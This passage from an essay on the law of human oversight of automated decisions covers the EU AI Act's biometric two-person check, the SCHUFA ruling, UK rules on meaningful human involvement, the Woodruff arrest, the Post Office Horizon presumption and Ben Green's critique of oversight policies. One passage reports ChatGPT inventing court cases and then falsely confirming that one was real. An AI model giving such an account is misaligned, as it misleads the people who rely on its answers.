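### The two-person check

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match and allows the system's operator to be one of the two people.

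The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to someone being detained. Police will still not be allowed to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match from recorded images. That protection may be weak if an officer can satisfy it by comparing the same two faces again, as in the Lipps case, so requiring evidence other than the face would be better.

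None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as credit, public services or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
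| Already in use, but intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A public office that installs high-risk software in 2026 and never significantly changes its design could therefore wait until 2030.

### What counts as a human decision

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people generally have a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

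The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay loans. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal website, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to the refusal of a loan.

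The judges ruled that the credit score itself was an automated decision if banks gave it "a determining role" (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). Otherwise, a rejected borrower could have been stuck between a bank that did not know how the agency had calculated the score and an agency that claimed to have decided nothing. The ruling put responsibility on the agency because it understood the calculation, even though a bank employee made the final decision. It did not ban credit scores, because the German court still had to decide whether an exception applied.

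Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an office could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions. A clerk may understand automation bias and have full authority to overrule the software, but if she almost always follows its score, the score may still determine the result. High agreement alone should not count as proof that a decision was automated, though, because a careful clerk would also agree with software that was nearly always right.

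Britain has moved away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". Most of its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may make many such decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. According to Inside Privacy, the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described this as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

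The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but ministers can make regulations about what counts. In its consultation draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer must look at each person's case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the people whose cases nobody checked would have had no human involvement.

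The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator asked about automated recruitment thought their managers made the decisions, but the evidence suggested that many were mistaken. In its illustration, software rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager reads the green applications carefully but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Successful applicants are therefore chosen by a human, but the rejections are effectively automated, even though the manager clicks to confirm them.

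The clerk who reads each file and can overrule the flag would probably meet this test. A clerk who sees only the flag would not, because she cannot consider the relevant facts. Yet an office has a reason to exaggerate her role, because claimants have the right to contest decisions under these rules only if the decisions are automated. If the office persuades the regulator that her signature is meaningful, claimants lose that right, though they may have other ways to appeal.

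The intelligence services have an easier test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore avoid that label if an officer could have intervened but never did.

### Three ways courts place responsibility

Courts also have to deal with mistakes that these rules did not prevent. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial recognition had led them to her photograph, and the victim had then picked her out of a set of pictures. She spent ten hours in jail before police admitted their mistake.

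In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the arrest warrant. The Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that Levy found the arrest troubling, but ruled that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. The officer did not immediately know about evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer said police should have kept investigating, and planned to appeal.

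The ruling does not mean that the officer used the software well, because probable cause is a much lower standard than good detective work. American courts generally don't require officers to keep looking for contrary evidence once they have probable cause. The victim's choice was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had already selected Woodruff for her resemblance to the suspect. Detroit police have since stopped making arrests based on photo line-ups that come from a facial recognition search, which addresses this problem better than a damages award against one officer would have.

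Judges have been less forgiving of lawyers. In the best-known case, from 2023, two New York lawyers for a client suing the airline Avianca submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He accepted that lawyers may use AI, but held that they must make sure their filings are accurate. He also criticised the two for standing by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

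Delegating the work to someone else has not been a good excuse either. In 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim that cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The client had done the research using AI, and his solicitor had relied on that research. The court referred the solicitor to his professional regulator. By November 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court cases worldwide involving AI-invented material. Not all led to a penalty, and many involved people without a lawyer.

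Until 2000, prosecutors in English criminal courts who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament then removed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it had not. This put the burden on defendants who disputed a computer record. The presumption saves time when nobody doubts the record, as with many phone records. But sub-postmasters accused on the basis of figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, needed evidence of its faults, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

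Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, but no reform had become law by the end of that year. Returning to the old rule could force prosecutors to prove that computers were working properly in thousands of routine cases where this is obvious. A narrower reform could require them to disclose known faults and records of changes whenever a case depends on a complex system's calculations, which would put the work on the people who have the information.

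### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks many rules about human oversight make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and others demanded meaningful human input. His argument has two steps:

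1. People are mostly unable to perform the checks that these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and often can't tell the two apart.
2. The promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm. When it fails, officials can blame the front-line worker instead of the people who bought or built it.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works. Under this proposal, the public would be able to review the justification before the agency adopts the algorithm.

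The first step is too strong as a general claim, because Howard and colleagues' volunteers rejected most of the false face matches they saw, and some people check well when they have good evidence and enough time. The second step is more persuasive. In the dispute over the British police threshold, for example, human review was given as a reason to accept more errors before anyone had shown that it could remove them.

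Organisations still have good reason to name a human decision-maker. Someone whose payments have stopped needs a person who can listen to her, explain the decision and reverse it. A computer cannot owe her an apology or lose its job, and Elish agrees that this makes it reasonable to hold humans accountable. If an organisation names nobody, each person involved can claim that the decision was someone else's. A named person also has a reason to ask, before harm occurs, for better software or more time.

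This case allows the named person to be a manager instead of the clerk, and a manager who chose the threshold, knows the error rate and can switch the software off is often the better choice. The clerk could still correct individual mistakes, while the manager would answer for the number that reach the clerk. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this arrangement. The demand's main drawback is delay, which could harm people if the existing manual system makes more mistakes than the software would.

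### Why a lawyer can answer for a citation

Judges could punish lawyers for citing invented cases without knowing how ChatGPT works, because a lawyer can look up a citation in a database independent of the chatbot. She should not cite a case she cannot find there, and she can read the ones she finds to see whether they support her argument. This takes minutes, and she can do it before anyone relies on the document. Asking ChatGPT whether its own case was real was not an independent check, because the answer came from the same system.

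A clerk who sees only a flag on a claim has nothing to check it against, however long she spends. Punishing her for an error would not help her find the next one, and might only lead her to reject flags at random.

A lawyer's position becomes more like the clerk's when the AI's work is harder to check. Suppose it searches 200,000 company documents and reports that none of them mentions a defect. There is no citation to look up, and she can't read them all. If she read 300 chosen at random and none mentioned a defect, she could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the collection did, but that could still be almost 2,000 documents. She can take responsibility for choosing a sensible test and telling the court about its limits, but she cannot honestly promise that none of the documents mentions a defect.
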